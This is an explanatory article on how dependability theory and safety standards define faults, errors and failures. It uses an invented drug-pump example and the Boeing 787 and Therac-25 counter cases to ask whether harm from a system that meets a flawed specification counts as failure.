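# Failure and Specification in Dependability Theory: How Harm from a System That Meets Its Specification Is Classified

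## What are faults, errors and failures?

Dependability theory is the branch of computer engineering concerned with how computer systems go wrong and how far people can justifiably rely on them. The computers of the late 1940s and 1950s had such unreliable parts that engineers added error-correcting codes, duplicate units and voting circuits to get usable results. In 1980 specialists from the IEEE Computer Society and the International Federation for Information Processing formed a joint committee to settle the field's basic terms. The best-known version of their work is *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published in 2004 by Algirdas Avižienis, Jean-Claude Laprie, Brian Randell and Carl Landwehr. Later writers often start from its definitions, sometimes altering them.

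### The basic terms

In the taxonomy, a system is anything that interacts with other things, and those other things (machines, programs, people, the physical world) are its environment. The definition covers both a single logic gate and a network with human operators. An invented example is a hospital pump that gives a patient a drug on request, one unit at a time, and must stop once it has delivered 300 units in a day. The pump is a system, and the patient, the nurses and the power supply are part of its environment.

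The function of a system is what people intend it to do. The specification is the written description of that function, and it can contain mistakes or gaps, which Avižienis and colleagues call specification faults. Suppose the pump's specification is accurate, and the limit it gives, 300 units, is the one the doctors want.

A system's service is its behaviour as its users perceive it, which leaves out much of what happens inside the system. A user is any other system, human or not, that receives the service. Users receive it at the service interface, which for the pump is the end of the tube. Service is correct when it implements the system's function. A failure is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service, and the period of incorrect service that follows is an outage.

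An error is the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error. Randell (2008), in *System Complexity, Dependability and Failures*, describes a failure as an event, an error as a state and a fault as a cause. He accepts other names for them as long as people keep the three ideas separate.

### From fault to failure

A fault is dormant while it produces no error, and it can stay dormant for years. When some input or condition activates it, it produces an error. The error produces further errors as the system continues computing, which is called propagation. If one of these errors reaches the service interface and alters the service, the system fails. In *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, Laprie adds a last step, causation, in which the failure of one system causes a fault in another.

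The invented pump keeps the day's total in an 8-bit register, a small piece of memory that can hold whole numbers from 0 to 255. Before each unit, the software checks whether the total has reached 300 and, if so, stops the pump. At midnight it resets the total to 0. But the register cannot hold 300. When the 256th unit adds 1 to 255, the register returns to 0.

| Units delivered so far today | Register holds | Stage in the chain |
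|---|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | The true total | The fault is dormant |
| 256 | 0 | The fault becomes active and produces an error |
| 257 to 300 | 1 to 44 | The error persists, but the service is still correct |
| 301 | 45 | The pump fails |

The fault is the narrow register. The pump left the factory with it, but a patient who never needs more than 200 units a day will never activate it, and neither will a tester who tries only ordinary doses. Replacing the pump with another of the same model would not help, because the fault is in the design. Safety standards call failures with this kind of cause systematic.

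The error is the false total, which appears at the 256th unit. At first it doesn't affect the patient, because the pump should deliver the 257th unit and does. If the patient stops asking at 280, the software clears the register at midnight, and the pump has had an error without a failure. Avižienis and colleagues give two reasons why an error may not cause a failure. First, the system may never use the incorrect part of its state, or may overwrite it in time. Second, the system may have redundancy, such as another, wider counter that cuts the motor at 300 regardless of what the first one holds.

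Without such a counter, the error propagates. After 300 units the register holds 44. The software compares 44 with 300 and gets the result "below the limit", which is a second error produced by the first. The motor turns, and the failure occurs when the 301st unit leaves the tube.

Where the error ends and the failure begins depends on where the service interface lies. If the pump also showed nurses the running total on a screen, the screen would be part of the service, and the pump would fail 45 units sooner, when the displayed total dropped from 255 to 0.

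### Two real counters

Engineers have found faults of this kind in real machines, in one case through laboratory testing before any accident. A US Federal Aviation Administration directive (Federal Register, 2015) addressed a software counter in the Boeing 787's generator control units. After 248 days of continuous power, the counter would overflow and its unit would go into failsafe mode. If the aircraft's four main units had all started at the same time, they would all go into failsafe mode together, and the aircraft would lose all its alternating-current power, possibly in flight. The agency ordered operators to switch off the electrical power at least every 120 days while Boeing prepared new software.

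Switching off the power leaves the fault in place but keeps it dormant, because the counter never gets high enough to overflow. The case also shows a limit of redundancy, since four units protect well against one of them wearing out but much less well against a design mistake they all share. Avižienis and colleagues use the term "common-mode failures" for failures caused by similar errors.

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, had a counter even more like the pump's, and it led to a patient receiving an overdose. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how this happened in the second accident at Yakima, Washington. While staff prepared a treatment, one software routine ran several hundred times, and each pass added one to a one-byte variable. The software checked the position of a part called the upper collimator only if the variable wasn't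 zero. On every 256th pass the variable rolled over to zero, so the software skipped the check.

Usually the variable's return to zero did no harm, because the next pass made it 1 again. At Yakima, the operator pressed the "set" button while the variable was at zero, so the software skipped the check and turned on the full beam with the machine still in the position for lining up the patient. In the taxonomy's terms, the fault was the decision to count upwards in a single byte, the error was the zero, and the failure was the beam. The manufacturer repaired the software by setting the variable to a fixed nonzero value on each pass.

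Accidents that depend on such a coincidence are hard to reproduce. Avižienis and colleagues call most of the development faults that remain in large and complex software "elusive", meaning that their activation depends on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests. In *Dependability and its Threats*, Avižienis, Laprie and Randell report that development faults cause roughly 60% of the failures that result from non-malicious faults in computer systems such as transaction servers and telephone exchanges. For larger controlled systems, such as commercial aircraft, they put the share at 15–20%, well below that of human mistakes during operation. They add that investigators can often trace those mistakes to development faults.

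### Why one system's failure is another's fault

A system consists of components, each of which is itself a system. The service of the pump's counter, for example, is to supply the control software with the day's total. When it supplies 0 instead of 256, the counter has failed, but the pump has not yet failed because what comes out of the tube is still correct. The false total is therefore a failure of the counter and an error inside the pump, so which word applies depends on which system is meant.

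The same step repeats one level up. The pump is a component of a hospital ward, which also contains nurses, alarms and other equipment. Delivering the 301st unit is a failure of the pump, and it is a fault for the ward because it causes an error there, too much of the drug in a patient's blood. The ward does not fail if a nurse notices the error and treats the patient in time, but it may fail if nobody notices. Randell writes the chain as failure, fault, error, failure, fault, with dots at both ends because it has no natural first or last link.

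He counts a component's failure as a fault for the surrounding system only if that system relies on the component in the relevant respect. Suppose the nurses fit a separate valve that closes the line at 300 units. The pump's counter is no more reliable than before, but the ward no longer depends on it for the daily limit.

The chain can also be traced back from the machine to the people who designed it. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, a 2001 report by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, gives an example in which a programmer's error leads to a failure to write the correct instruction, which results in a dormant fault in the software. One could go on to ask why the programmer made the error, and then why the company hired that programmer or skipped the review. The report answers that "fault is a concept that serves to stop recursion", which is why it defines a fault as a judged or supposed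 cause. A maintenance engineer may stop at "this pump is defective" and a developer at "the register is too narrow", and both have named a fault. Where they stop depends on what each of them can do about it, and the definition doesn't make either answer the real one.

### Other uses of the same words

Some sources use these terms differently, which can mislead readers. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) follows a reliability engineering tradition that defines a fault as the state of being unable to perform a required function, a state that often follows a failure. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) states that the terms have no consistent meaning across standards, and adopts definitions in which an error can also be a human action. Under those definitions, the programmer's choice of register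 could itself count as the error in the pump example.

Other writers keep the 2004 chain. *6G Resilience* (2025), a white paper on mobile networks, still describes failure as a departure from correct service. *A Failure Mode Taxonomy and Severity Model for Ethereum Smart Contracts* (2026) keeps the order of the three terms but describes failure as a deviation of the service from its specification. Both definitions lead to the same classification for the pump because its specification is accurate, but they can lead to different ones when a specification is wrong. Randell (2004), in *Facing Up to Faults*, regrets that research communities use different terms but thinks the concepts matter more. That seems right for most of these variations, though changing what failure is measured against changes more than the terminology.

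### Reliability and safety

The 2004 taxonomy defines dependability both as the ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust and as the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Under the second definition, a system can be dependable even if it sometimes fails, which matters because nearly every system fails at some time.

Dependability consists of five attributes, two of which matter most here. Reliability is continuity of correct service, and safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for the users and the environment. The others are availability (readiness for correct service), integrity and maintainability. Standards bodies often define reliability slightly differently. *Reliability and Availability in Virtualized Networks* (2025) cites the European telecommunications body ETSI, which defines it as the probability that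 a component can perform a required function for a given time. Under either definition, we need to know what a system should do before we can say how reliable it is.

A system's reliability does not determine its safety. A pump that stops after ten units every morning is unreliable, but it may still be safe if the drug is a mild painkiller. The pump with the narrow register might deliver correct service for years to patients who need modest doses, then kill someone the first day it fails.

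The definition of safety also does not mention correct service, only consequences. Read literally, it would count a catastrophe against a system's safety even if the service had been correct throughout. Avižienis and colleagues narrow this in the 2001 report when they make safety measurable. They treat correct service and harmless failures as one safe state, so correct service always counts as safe. They then measure the time until a catastrophic failure, which makes safety "reliability with respect to catastrophic failures".

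A system can also do harm while meeting its written specification, because the specification is ambiguous, incomplete or mistaken. We call this compliant harm. Has such a system failed, and if so, what were the fault and the error?

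## Is failure measured against the specification or the intended function?

Suppose the doctors want the pump to stop at 200 units a day, but someone typing the specification writes 300. This time the engineers fit a wide enough register, and the pump does exactly what the specification says. A patient asks for a 201st unit and gets it. Whether the pump has failed depends on whether we compare it with the specification or with what the doctors intended. The table shows how three pumps built from the mistyped specification would fare.

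| The pump stops after | Compared with the specification (300) | Compared with the function (200) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 units, because of a lucky bug | Fails by refusing the 201st unit | Correct |
| 250 units, because of another bug | Fails by refusing the 251st unit | Fails by delivering the 201st unit |
| 300 units | Correct | Fails by delivering the 201st unit |

By 2001 the main developers of dependability theory had adopted a definition of failure based on the system's function. It replaced the usual definition from the 1970s to the early 1990s, which was a departure from the specification. People often still summarise the theory using the older definition, under which the pump in the last row did not fail.

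### The authoritative specification

The older definition comes from Brian Randell's research group at the University of Newcastle upon Tyne. *Reliability Issues in Computing System Design* (Randell, Lee and Treleaven, 1978) defines a system's reliability as a measure of how well it conforms to "some authoritative specification of its behavior". A failure occurs when the system's behaviour deviates from that specification. Randell, Lee and Treleaven held that nobody can say anything about a system's reliability without such a specification.

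Randell and colleagues had considered using the users' expectations instead, but objected that expectations can be mistaken and can change almost arbitrarily, perhaps because of experience with the system itself. Their example is a time-sharing service, in which many people share one computer. The service tends to lose its users' current work, so the users would probably learn to save copies often and become satisfied with it. If reliability meant meeting expectations, the service would have become more reliable while still losing as much work as before. Randell and colleagues therefore separated a system's reliability from the reliance people place on it.

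A written standard also has practical advantages. Engineers can test a machine against it before anyone depends on the machine, and they can count the deviations. The 1978 paper, for example, defines availability as the fraction of time that a system meets its specification. A failure can count even if nobody notices it. Smith, in *A Survey of Software Fault Tolerance Techniques* (1988), quotes Lee and Morgan, who required only that a strict application of the standard could have revealed the failure. They called this standard the Authoritative System Reference, which Smith describes as essentially an ideal specification.

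The disadvantage is that the specification itself can never be wrong. Anderson and Lee, also of the Newcastle group, accepted this openly in the early 1980s. *Fundamental Concepts for Fault Tolerant Systems* (Garnsworthy, 1990) reports that they used the specification to decide whether behaviour was acceptable in any situation, and that they made its role "absolute" for the purpose of definition. Smith reports that they called behaviour outside the specification unreliable, and unwanted behaviour within it only "undesirable". The pump that stops at 300 is therefore reliable, though its behaviour is undesirable. This word covers harm from a system that meets its specification, but under their definition such harm involves no failure, so an investigator has no error or fault to look for.

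Garnsworthy, who wrote his doctoral thesis at Newcastle, draws some odd conclusions from the definition. If a computer's specification covers only the bits going in and out, and the computer gives an electric shock to someone who touches it, he writes that we cannot say whether it has failed with respect to that specification. If a system accepts an input that its specification does not cover, it cannot fail with respect to that specification then or later. His remedy is to write a further specification that covers the shock or the input.

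He also points out that an authoritative specification need not exist when construction begins, because its only role is to separate acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. The hospital could therefore write "200" into an authoritative specification after the pump had arrived, and the pump would then fail against it. But the engineers could not have tested the pump against a document that did not yet exist, so the hospital would have lost the main advantage of a written standard.

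The 1978 paper is less strict than its definition of failure suggests, because Randell and colleagues included "a misunderstood or inadequate specification" among the possible faults, whether it describes a component or the service of the whole system. If the counter's specification requires 8 bits, a counter that meets it can still make the pump deviate from the pump's specification, so the pump fails and the counter's specification is the fault. The whole-system case is harder to explain, because a pump that meets its own specification never fails under the paper's definition. An inadequate specification of the whole pump can therefore be a fault only if the pump has some further standard to deviate from. Randell and colleagues did not pursue this, and said that how people arrive at specifications and validate them was a large topic worth discussing in its own right.

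### Laprie's definitions from 1982 to 1995

In 1982, when the field's specialists presented their first position papers on terminology, Jean-Claude Laprie defined dependability as a system's ability to accomplish the tasks, or provide the services, "which are expected from it". Parhami quotes this definition in *From Defects to Failures* (1988) and explains that it uses "expected" instead of "specified" to cover slips in the specification as well as mistakes in design and implementation. The doctors expect the pump to stop at 200, so a pump that continues to 300 does not provide the expected service, even if its specification allows this.

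Laprie soon dropped the word. His 1985 synthesis of the position papers defined dependability through the quality of the delivered service and, according to Garnsworthy, defined failure as a deviation of the delivered service from the specified service. Parhami called the 1985 version a step backwards, though his objection was that "quality" was less precise than "trustworthiness and continuity", which Carter, another contributor, had proposed in 1982.

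The committee's discussions led to Laprie's book *Dependability* (1992), in which he aimed for "informal but precise definitions" that the whole field could accept. The book contains an English text, a glossary and translations into French, German, Italian and Japanese.

De Florio's chapter on "the Laprie model" in *A Fault-Tolerance Linguistic Structure for Distributed Applications* (2000) draws on the 1985 paper, the 1992 book and two later revisions. In this model, a user experiences a failure when the service deviates from its specification. Specifications are "agreed descriptions" of how the system should respond, and how soon, to any input in any initial state. Requiring agreement partly addresses the Newcastle worry about changeable expectations, because one party cannot rewrite the description whenever it is disappointed. It does not solve the problem of the mistyped limit, since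 the hospital and the manufacturer may both have signed the specification with 300 in it.

Rushby (1994), in *Critical System Properties*, read the same framework more broadly, explaining correctness as conformity with "requirements, specifications, and expectations". By that standard, no pump could be correct under the mistyped specification, because stopping at 200 breaches the specification and stopping at 300 breaches the doctors' expectations. Rushby also warned that even the correct operation of a computer system can have serious consequences if its builders worked from flawed requirements. Here "correct" must mean "as the requirements state", which is narrower than his own explanation of the word. He described compliant harm quite accurately but, like Anderson and Lee, did not classify it as failure.

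Avižienis and colleagues, in their history of the terminology, credit a 1995 chapter by Laprie with analyzing the problems of inadequate system specifications. By 2001 the definition of failure had also changed.

### The definition by function

The 2001 report by Avižienis and colleagues measures failure against the system's function. The report allows for two reasons why a system may fail: it departs from its specification, or the specification itself gives a poor description of the function. Randell was one of the report's three authors, so by then he had put his name to both definitions.

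The 2004 taxonomy keeps this wording almost unchanged but adds a paragraph that explicitly defines failure by the function, "not with respect to the description of the function stated in the functional specification". It adds that service that complies with the specification may be unacceptable to the users, and that such service uncovers a specification fault. On this definition, the pump that stops at 300 does fail. The fault is the 300 in the document, the error is the 300 that the software holds as its limit, and the failure is the delivery of the 201st unit.

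Avižienis and colleagues divide specification faults into omissions and commissions, as they do human-made faults in general. An omission is something people should have done but didn't, and a commission is something they did wrongly. Their examples include misinterpretations, unwarranted assumptions, inconsistencies and typographical mistakes. The 300 is a typographical mistake, and so a commission. An example of an omission would be a pump specification that never mentions air in the line. If the pump then pushed a bubble into the patient's vein, it wouldn't violate the specification, but no doctor would call that part of the pump's function.

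Smith writes, "What has been proved is what has been specified", and illustrates an omission with a sorting program. A proof that the program always outputs strings in alphabetical order does not establish that they are the strings the user entered. A program that printed the same alphabetical list for every input would also meet that specification.

Garnsworthy describes a narrower use of "specification fault" by Cristian, in which a specification is at fault if it defines no response for some possible input. People can search for such gaps using only the document. They would not find the 300 that way, because the document does define a response to the 201st request, and they would have to ask the doctors to learn that the response is wrong.

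The taxonomy also has a separate dependability and security specification, which sets how often and how badly a system may fail. This specification can omit something, such as part of the environment in which people will use the system, or set requirements that are too high. The US air traffic control project AAS originally limited complete outages to three seconds a year, and a new contract in 1994 raised the limit to five minutes. Avižienis and colleagues use the case to illustrate unjustifiably high requirements, which raise costs and may cause a project to fail. A specification fault therefore need not make a system dangerous, and correcting it may mean relaxing a requirement.

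The researchers who define failure by function acknowledge that this makes failures harder to identify. When the specification is at fault, people may recognise an event as a failure only afterwards, for instance from its consequences. Failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable", and identifying them may take judgement. In 1978 Randell and colleagues had held that only errors and faults required judgement. They argued that several changes to a design might have prevented the same failure, so someone must decide which design was intended before anybody can say what was wrong with the actual one. They considered failure itself simple to identify, since one had only to consult the specification, but that is not enough if the specification can also be wrong.

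The definitions in the 2004 text make the function the standard for failure. If users find the service unacceptable, that is better understood as evidence that the specification has missed part of the function. For example, if doctors intended a pump to deliver 200 units and it does, it has not failed just because the patient wants 250. The patient's complaint would be a reason to check the specification against what the doctors intended, and the check would find nothing wrong. However, the text does not state whose intentions decide the matter. Randell addresses that separately with his idea of a judgemental system, meaning whoever or whatever decides that another system has failed.

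The pump that stops at 200 because of a bug violates its specification, but it delivers correct service as Avižienis and colleagues define it, because it implements the function. They also write that a service fails "either because it does not comply with the functional specification" or because the specification is inadequate. Read literally, this means the pump has failed. The sentence is better read as explaining where failures come from, since they plainly state that they define failure by the function. The bug still matters because, if someone corrects the specification to 200 and the engineers update the software, nobody knows where the pump will stop.

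The choice of standard also changes how many failures are recorded. Suppose that patients in a trial ask for more than 200 units on 40 days. Testers who compare the pump with its specification would record no failures, while the doctors, who compare it with its intended function, would record 40. Patients should care about the doctors' figure, but nobody could have calculated it before someone noticed the typing mistake. Under the taxonomy, engineers address this by justifying both that the specifications are adequate and that the system is likely to meet them. Testing helps greatly with showing that the system meets its specification, but judging adequacy means comparing the specification with an intention that may never have been written down.

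### Why the older definition survives

The definition by function is now more than twenty years old, but many writers still define failure by the specification. *A Failure Mode Taxonomy and Severity Model for Ethereum Smart Contracts* (2026) cites the 2004 taxonomy as its source for this older wording. Elsewhere it describes failures as deviations from "intended behavior or the expected ledger state", so it uses specification, intention and expectation as standards. This may not matter much for the paper's main purpose, which is to sort failures by their observable effects. It would matter for a contract that follows its written rules exactly but loses its users' money in a way nobody intended. That would be a failure under the definition by function but not under the definition by specification.

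A hurried reader of the 2004 text can easily take the intended function and the specification as interchangeable. The text introduces the function as what the system is intended to do and, in the same sentence, names the functional specification as the description of that function. The paragraph that separates the two comes several pages later. The text itself blurs the distinction at one point, where it refers to a "total failure to deliver the specified service". In most everyday cases the specification is accurate, so treating the two as the same does no harm.

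A short summary can still be accurate. Avižienis and colleagues state the departure from correct service and both of its possible reasons in one sentence on a conference slide. *Dependability*, a set of lecture slides from a 2019–20 university course, also gives the newer definition nearly word for word.

### Parhami's objection

In 1988, Parhami saw merit in Laprie's word "expected" but warned that if we expect too much of a system, the definition is "an invitation to blame our misguided expectations on the system's undependability". Under that definition, a patient who believes that the pump will cure the disease, when it only relieves the pain, could call it undependable. The objection also applies to the 2004 definition if "intended" means whatever the users had hoped for.

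Parhami himself offered a partial answer, suggesting that realistic and precise expectations might count as another form of specification, possibly a higher-level one. He didn't develop this idea, and his own definition of dependability returned to "specified actions" and "specified results". Yet a few pages later he described a failed system as one that "isn't delivering what is expected of it".

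The best reply combines his suggestion with the change from "expected" to "intended" and Garnsworthy's rule that a system always fails with respect to a particular specification. Nobody who commissioned or designed the pump intended it to cure anything, so the patient's disappointment does not show that it failed. Under Garnsworthy's rule, two people who disagree about whether the pump has failed must be using different specifications, perhaps because they read the same document differently. Anyone handling a complaint should therefore ask for the specification behind it. Once the patient and the doctors have written theirs down, other people can check whether each is realistic, precise and consistent with the pump's purpose. The doctors' limit of 200 would meet these criteria, unlike the patient's expectation of a cure.

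It also helps to distinguish failure from blame. Calling the 201st unit a failure does not blame the engineers who built the pump, because they correctly followed a specification that contained the fault. Parhami worried that the system would be blamed for somebody else's mistake, but investigators can use the fault–error–failure chain to record whose mistake it was.

This reply works well for the typing mistake, where the doctors had a number in mind before anyone built the pump, but less well for cases nobody had considered. Garnsworthy's rule alone cannot settle those cases, because for almost any behaviour someone can write a specification that it violates. Suppose a patient receives 200 units just before midnight, the pump resets its total, and the patient receives 200 more just after. The doctors may sincerely say they never intended this. But they may never have thought about midnight,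 which makes it hard to tell whether they already had an intention or formed an expectation when they saw the result. In such cases, Parhami's objection still largely holds.

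## How do safety standards treat mistakes in specification and design?

Safety standards list a wrong specification among the causes of failure, which seems to support the doctors' view of the pump with the mistyped limit. Their definitions of failure are less clear, because most refer to a "required" function or to performing "as required", and the requirement could be the 300 in the specification, the 200 the doctors meant, or whatever limit would have kept the patient safe.

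The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes standards for electrical technology, and its general vocabulary is IEC 60050. The dependability terms appeared in the *International Electrotechnical Vocabulary* (1990) until the *International electrotechnical vocabulary* (2015) replaced that edition. The 2015 edition was still current in 2025, though under review. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic systems that protect people from dangerous equipment, such as a system that shuts down an overheating chemical reactor. Its definitions are in Part 4. ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles, with the definitions in Part 1.

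| Standard | Failure | Fault | Systematic failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 60050, 1990 | End of an item's ability to perform a required function | State of being unable to perform a required function | Failure with a definite cause that only a change to the design, process or documents can remove |
| IEC 60050, 2015 | Loss of ability to perform as required | Inability to perform as required, due to an internal state | Failure that consistently occurs under particular conditions of handling, storage or use |
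| IEC 61508-4, 2010 | End of the ability to provide a required function, or operation other than as required | Abnormal condition that may reduce or remove the ability to perform a required function | As in IEC 60050, 1990 |
| ISO 26262-1, 2018 | End of an intended behaviour because of a fault | Abnormal condition that can cause a failure | Nearly as in IEC 60050, 1990 |

Under the 1990 definition, a failure is systematic if fitting an identical new part would not cure it. EEMUA's *Systematic Failures* reproduces this definition for users of industrial equipment. It is almost identical to the definition from IEC 61508-4 that appears in the entry *systematic failure* (2014) in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary.

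The 2015 wording depends instead on the conditions in which a failure occurs, and it is a little too broad. Suppose a worn seal leaks whenever the pump's pressure rises above a certain level. This failure is systematic under the 2015 wording because it occurs consistently under particular conditions, but not under the 1990 wording, because a new seal of the same kind cures it. The IEC seems to have noticed this, because a note in Electropedia's entry *systematic failure* (2015) states that not all reproducible failures are systematic.

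According to another note in that entry, the cause of a systematic failure lies in the item's specification, design, manufacture, installation, operation or maintenance. IEC 61508-4 similarly gives human error in the safety requirements specification as an example of a cause. The 300 looks like a typical systematic failure, because anyone can reproduce the overdose by requesting a 201st unit, every pump of that model will deliver it, and only a change to the documents and the software will stop it.

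### Why only random failures get a rate

IEC 61508 contrasts systematic failures with random hardware failures, which result from physical degradation and occur at unpredictable times. Nobody can tell when a particular motor will burn out, but engineers can estimate how many motors in a large batch will. If 1,000 motors run for 10,000 hours each and five burn out, the rate is one failure every two million operating hours. The estimate should hold for the next thousand motors if the factory builds them and the hospitals use them in the same way.

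Rates like this are also easy to combine. If a cut-off switch sticks once in every 1,000 demands, two switches that stick independently will both stick about once in a million demands. Engineers can therefore calculate how many switches they need.

None of this works for the mistaken figure of 300. Every pump contains it, so testing a thousand pumps reveals no more about it than testing one. A second cut-off built from the same document would have the same mistake, just as the Boeing 787's four generator control units all had the same mistake. Once somebody corrects the number, it will cause no more failures, so the record of past overdoses is a poor guide to future ones.

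IEC 61508 combines both kinds of failure in "safety integrity", which it defines as the probability that a safety system will satisfactorily perform its specified safety functions under the stated conditions and within a stated time. At the lowest of the standard's four levels of safety integrity, a system that acts only on demand must fail on fewer than one demand in ten, and at the highest, on fewer than one in 10,000. According to the notes to these definitions, quoted in *Integrity*, a chapter on the use of the word in engineering standards, engineers are to include all causes of dangerous failure, both random and systematic, but can usually quantify only the hardware part.

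For the systematic part, the standard therefore relies on controlling the development process. Developers have to follow certain methods for writing specifications, reviewing designs, testing software and managing changes, and the standard recommends more demanding methods at the higher levels. A careful process is expected to leave fewer mistakes in the product, even though nobody can calculate how many. A claim that a system will fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000 thus rests on both a calculation about parts wearing out and an argument that the developers worked carefully enough to make that calculation credible.

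Some practitioners dispute this division. *Random versus Systematic Failures*, a paper from the safety consultancy exida, reports that people who analyse failure records have "completely different interpretations" of the two terms. Some company records class most failures as systematic, and if analysts leave those out, the failure rate looks lower than the one users experience. exida also says analysts at some sites noticed that systematic failures still stop safety devices from working. The conditions that trigger these failures seem to arise at random, so the same probability models fit them.

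The objection is correct but incomplete. If patients ask for more than 200 units on 40 days out of 1,000, the pump fails on 4% of days, which is a valid rate. But the rate depends on the patients at least as much as on the pump, and could be 20% on a ward with patients in more pain. *Systematic Failures and Probability* (Schäbe, 2025) emphasizes the words "given conditions" in the usual definition of reliability as a probability. Those conditions matter much more for the mistyped 300 than for the motor. To estimate how often a specification mistake will cause failures, engineers need to know what the mistake is and how often its conditions arise. If they know that much, they should usually correct the specification instead.

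Schäbe considers hazard analysis one of the main tools against systematic failures. In a hazard analysis, engineers work out what could cause harm and write measures against it into the specification.

### Whether the fault comes first

In the dependability chain, a fault leads to an error, which leads to a failure, but the IEC vocabulary mostly puts the failure before the fault. When the pump's motor burns out, that event is the failure, and the fault is the state that lasts until someone fits a new motor. Del Frate (2014), in *Failure*, a doctoral thesis on how engineers use the concept, illustrates this with a graph by Rausand and Øien in which a machine's performance gradually declines. The failure occurs when performance crosses the limit of what is acceptable, and the fault is the state that follows. An error in this scheme is the gap between actual and target performance, so all three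 words have different meanings than they do in the chain.

IEC 61508-4 and ISO 26262-1 follow the chain's order, treating a fault as a condition that can cause a failure. The OPC Foundation, which publishes standards for industrial software, reproduces the IEC 61508-4 definition with a note that the IEC vocabulary defines "fault" differently. Both orders appear in adjacent entries in Electropedia's railway terms. The entry *failure* (2017) gives the general definition, loss of ability to perform as required. The next entry, *fault* (2017), defines a fault in a system as an abnormal condition that could lead to an error.

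Compagno and Borgo (2024), in *Ontological analysis of malfunctions*, call the two interpretations opposite but think they may be reconcilable. This seems right for worn parts, as long as we keep track of which system we mean. When the motor fails, it is then in a state of fault in the IEC's sense. That state is also a fault in the pump, in the sense used in the chain, and may cause the pump to fail.

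This reconciliation doesn't extend to the 300, because no part of the pump failed beforehand. The IEC vocabulary allows for such cases. A note in its entry *fault* (Electropedia, 2015) says that a fault may result from a deficiency in an earlier stage of an item's life, such as specification, and that engineers may then label it "specification". The entry *Fault* in IADC Lexicon, a drilling industry glossary, quotes a petroleum standard as saying that all failures cause faults, but not all faults are caused by failure.

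The term "specification fault" can be used under both the IEC's definitions and the 2004 taxonomy, but it refers to different things. For Avižienis and colleagues, the fault is the 300 in the document, while for the IEC it is the pump's resulting inability to stop at 200. If a manufacturer builds 1,000 pumps from the document, there is one specification fault in the first sense and 1,000 in the second. Anyone comparing fault statistics from two companies needs to know which of these each company counted.

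### Losing an ability that the pump never had

The IEC defined failure in 1990 as the termination of an ability, and since 2015 has defined it as the loss of one. A motor that burns out loses its ability to turn, but the mistyped pump never had the ability to stop at 200, so it could not lose it. On a strict reading, the pump has had a fault since it left the factory but has never failed, even if it has harmed patients.

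Del Frate points to a note in the 1990 vocabulary that a fault may exist without prior failure, and explains that an item may never have had the required ability, perhaps because of a design flaw or a manufacturing defect. This makes sense for faults, but it fits badly with the idea of systematic failure. Mistakes in a specification usually leave a product unable to do something from the start. If that rules out failure, most such mistakes can't cause a systematic failure, even though the notes list specification as a cause.

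Software makes the problem more obvious because it does not wear out, so a program that cannot do something after ten years could not do it on the first day either. Electropedia's entry *failure* (2020), written for lighting, keeps the 1990 definition and adds that the concept does not apply to items consisting only of software. That exclusion is consistent with the definition, but it would not much help someone investigating a software accident.

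One solution is to treat ability as varying with the situation. The pump can do what the doctors want for the first 200 units, but it loses that ability when the patient asks for another. People talk in much the same way about a program that fails when they open a large file, though the idea may sound contrived. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-4 offers a simpler solution, since its definition of failure also covers operation in any way other than as required. Under that wording, the pump fails by delivering the 201st unit, whatever it could do before, as long as "required" means a limit of 200 units.

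### Three meanings of "required"

To separate the possible meanings, suppose researchers later discover that patients with weak kidneys may stop breathing after 150 units. The doctors who chose 200 did not know this. The table compares the mistyped pump with a corrected one, whose document and software have both been changed to 200.

| What "required" means | Mistyped pump, stops at 300 | Corrected pump, stops at 200 |
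|---|---|---|
| The written requirement | Never fails | Never fails |
| The design intent | Fails at the 201st unit | Never fails |
| What safety needed | Fails at the 151st unit if the patient has weak kidneys | Fails at the 151st unit if the patient has weak kidneys |

Some engineers still support the first meaning. SEBoK's *Failure (glossary)*, part of an online guide to systems engineering, includes a 2012 definition from the International Council on Systems Engineering in which an item fails when part of it does not perform "as required by its specification". GlobalSpec's *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk*, an extract from a textbook glossary, includes the remark "Meaningless without performance spec" in its entry for failure.

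But if "required" means only what the documents state, a mistake in the specification of a whole system could never make that system fail, as under the Newcastle group's definition. It is then hard to see why the standards list specification as a cause, since the notes make no exception for such mistakes. The notes are easier to understand if "required" covers at least the design intent.

The definition of failure in ISO 26262-1 refers to "intended behaviour", which fits the second meaning better than the first. Del Frate and two colleagues defend something similar. They assessed thirty definitions of failure from the engineering literature against four criteria (accuracy, completeness, flexibility and clarity) and found that none met all four. They could not score two definitions for accuracy because these referred to "expected performance" without making clear whose expectations counted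 or whether they were legitimate.

Their own proposal defines failure as the inability of a process, product, service or system to meet the goals for which the design team developed it. They say explicitly that a product has failed if it meets its technical specifications but not its customers' needs, because meeting those needs was one of the team's goals. Only goals that the whole team has agreed on count, which prevents outsiders from adding new ones afterwards.

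Under this proposal, the pump that stops at 300 fails. Whether the corrected pump fails at the 151st unit is harder to decide, because it depends on how broadly we describe the team's goal. The pump succeeded if the goal was to stop at 200, but it failed if the goal was to relieve pain without endangering anyone and 200 was only the team's mistaken idea of how to do that. Both descriptions could be true of the same team. Describing the intent more broadly can therefore turn the second row of the table into the third without changing the definition.

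The third meaning is probably closest to what the patient cares about. Its disadvantage is that nobody could have known the pump was failing until the researchers published their discovery. Testers could not have checked for the failure, and the manufacturer could not have prevented it by reading the specification more carefully.

IEC 61508 does not use one meaning of failure throughout. Its examples of causes suggest that a system can fail because its safety requirements are wrong. Yet it measures safety integrity by the performance of the "specified safety functions". If the specified safety function of our pump is to stop at 300, a pump that stops at 300 every time has perfect safety integrity by that definition, even though the patient still receives the overdose.

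In the car industry, ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards caused by shortcomings in the intended functionality, including its specification, when nothing has malfunctioned.

### "Required function" in the two editions

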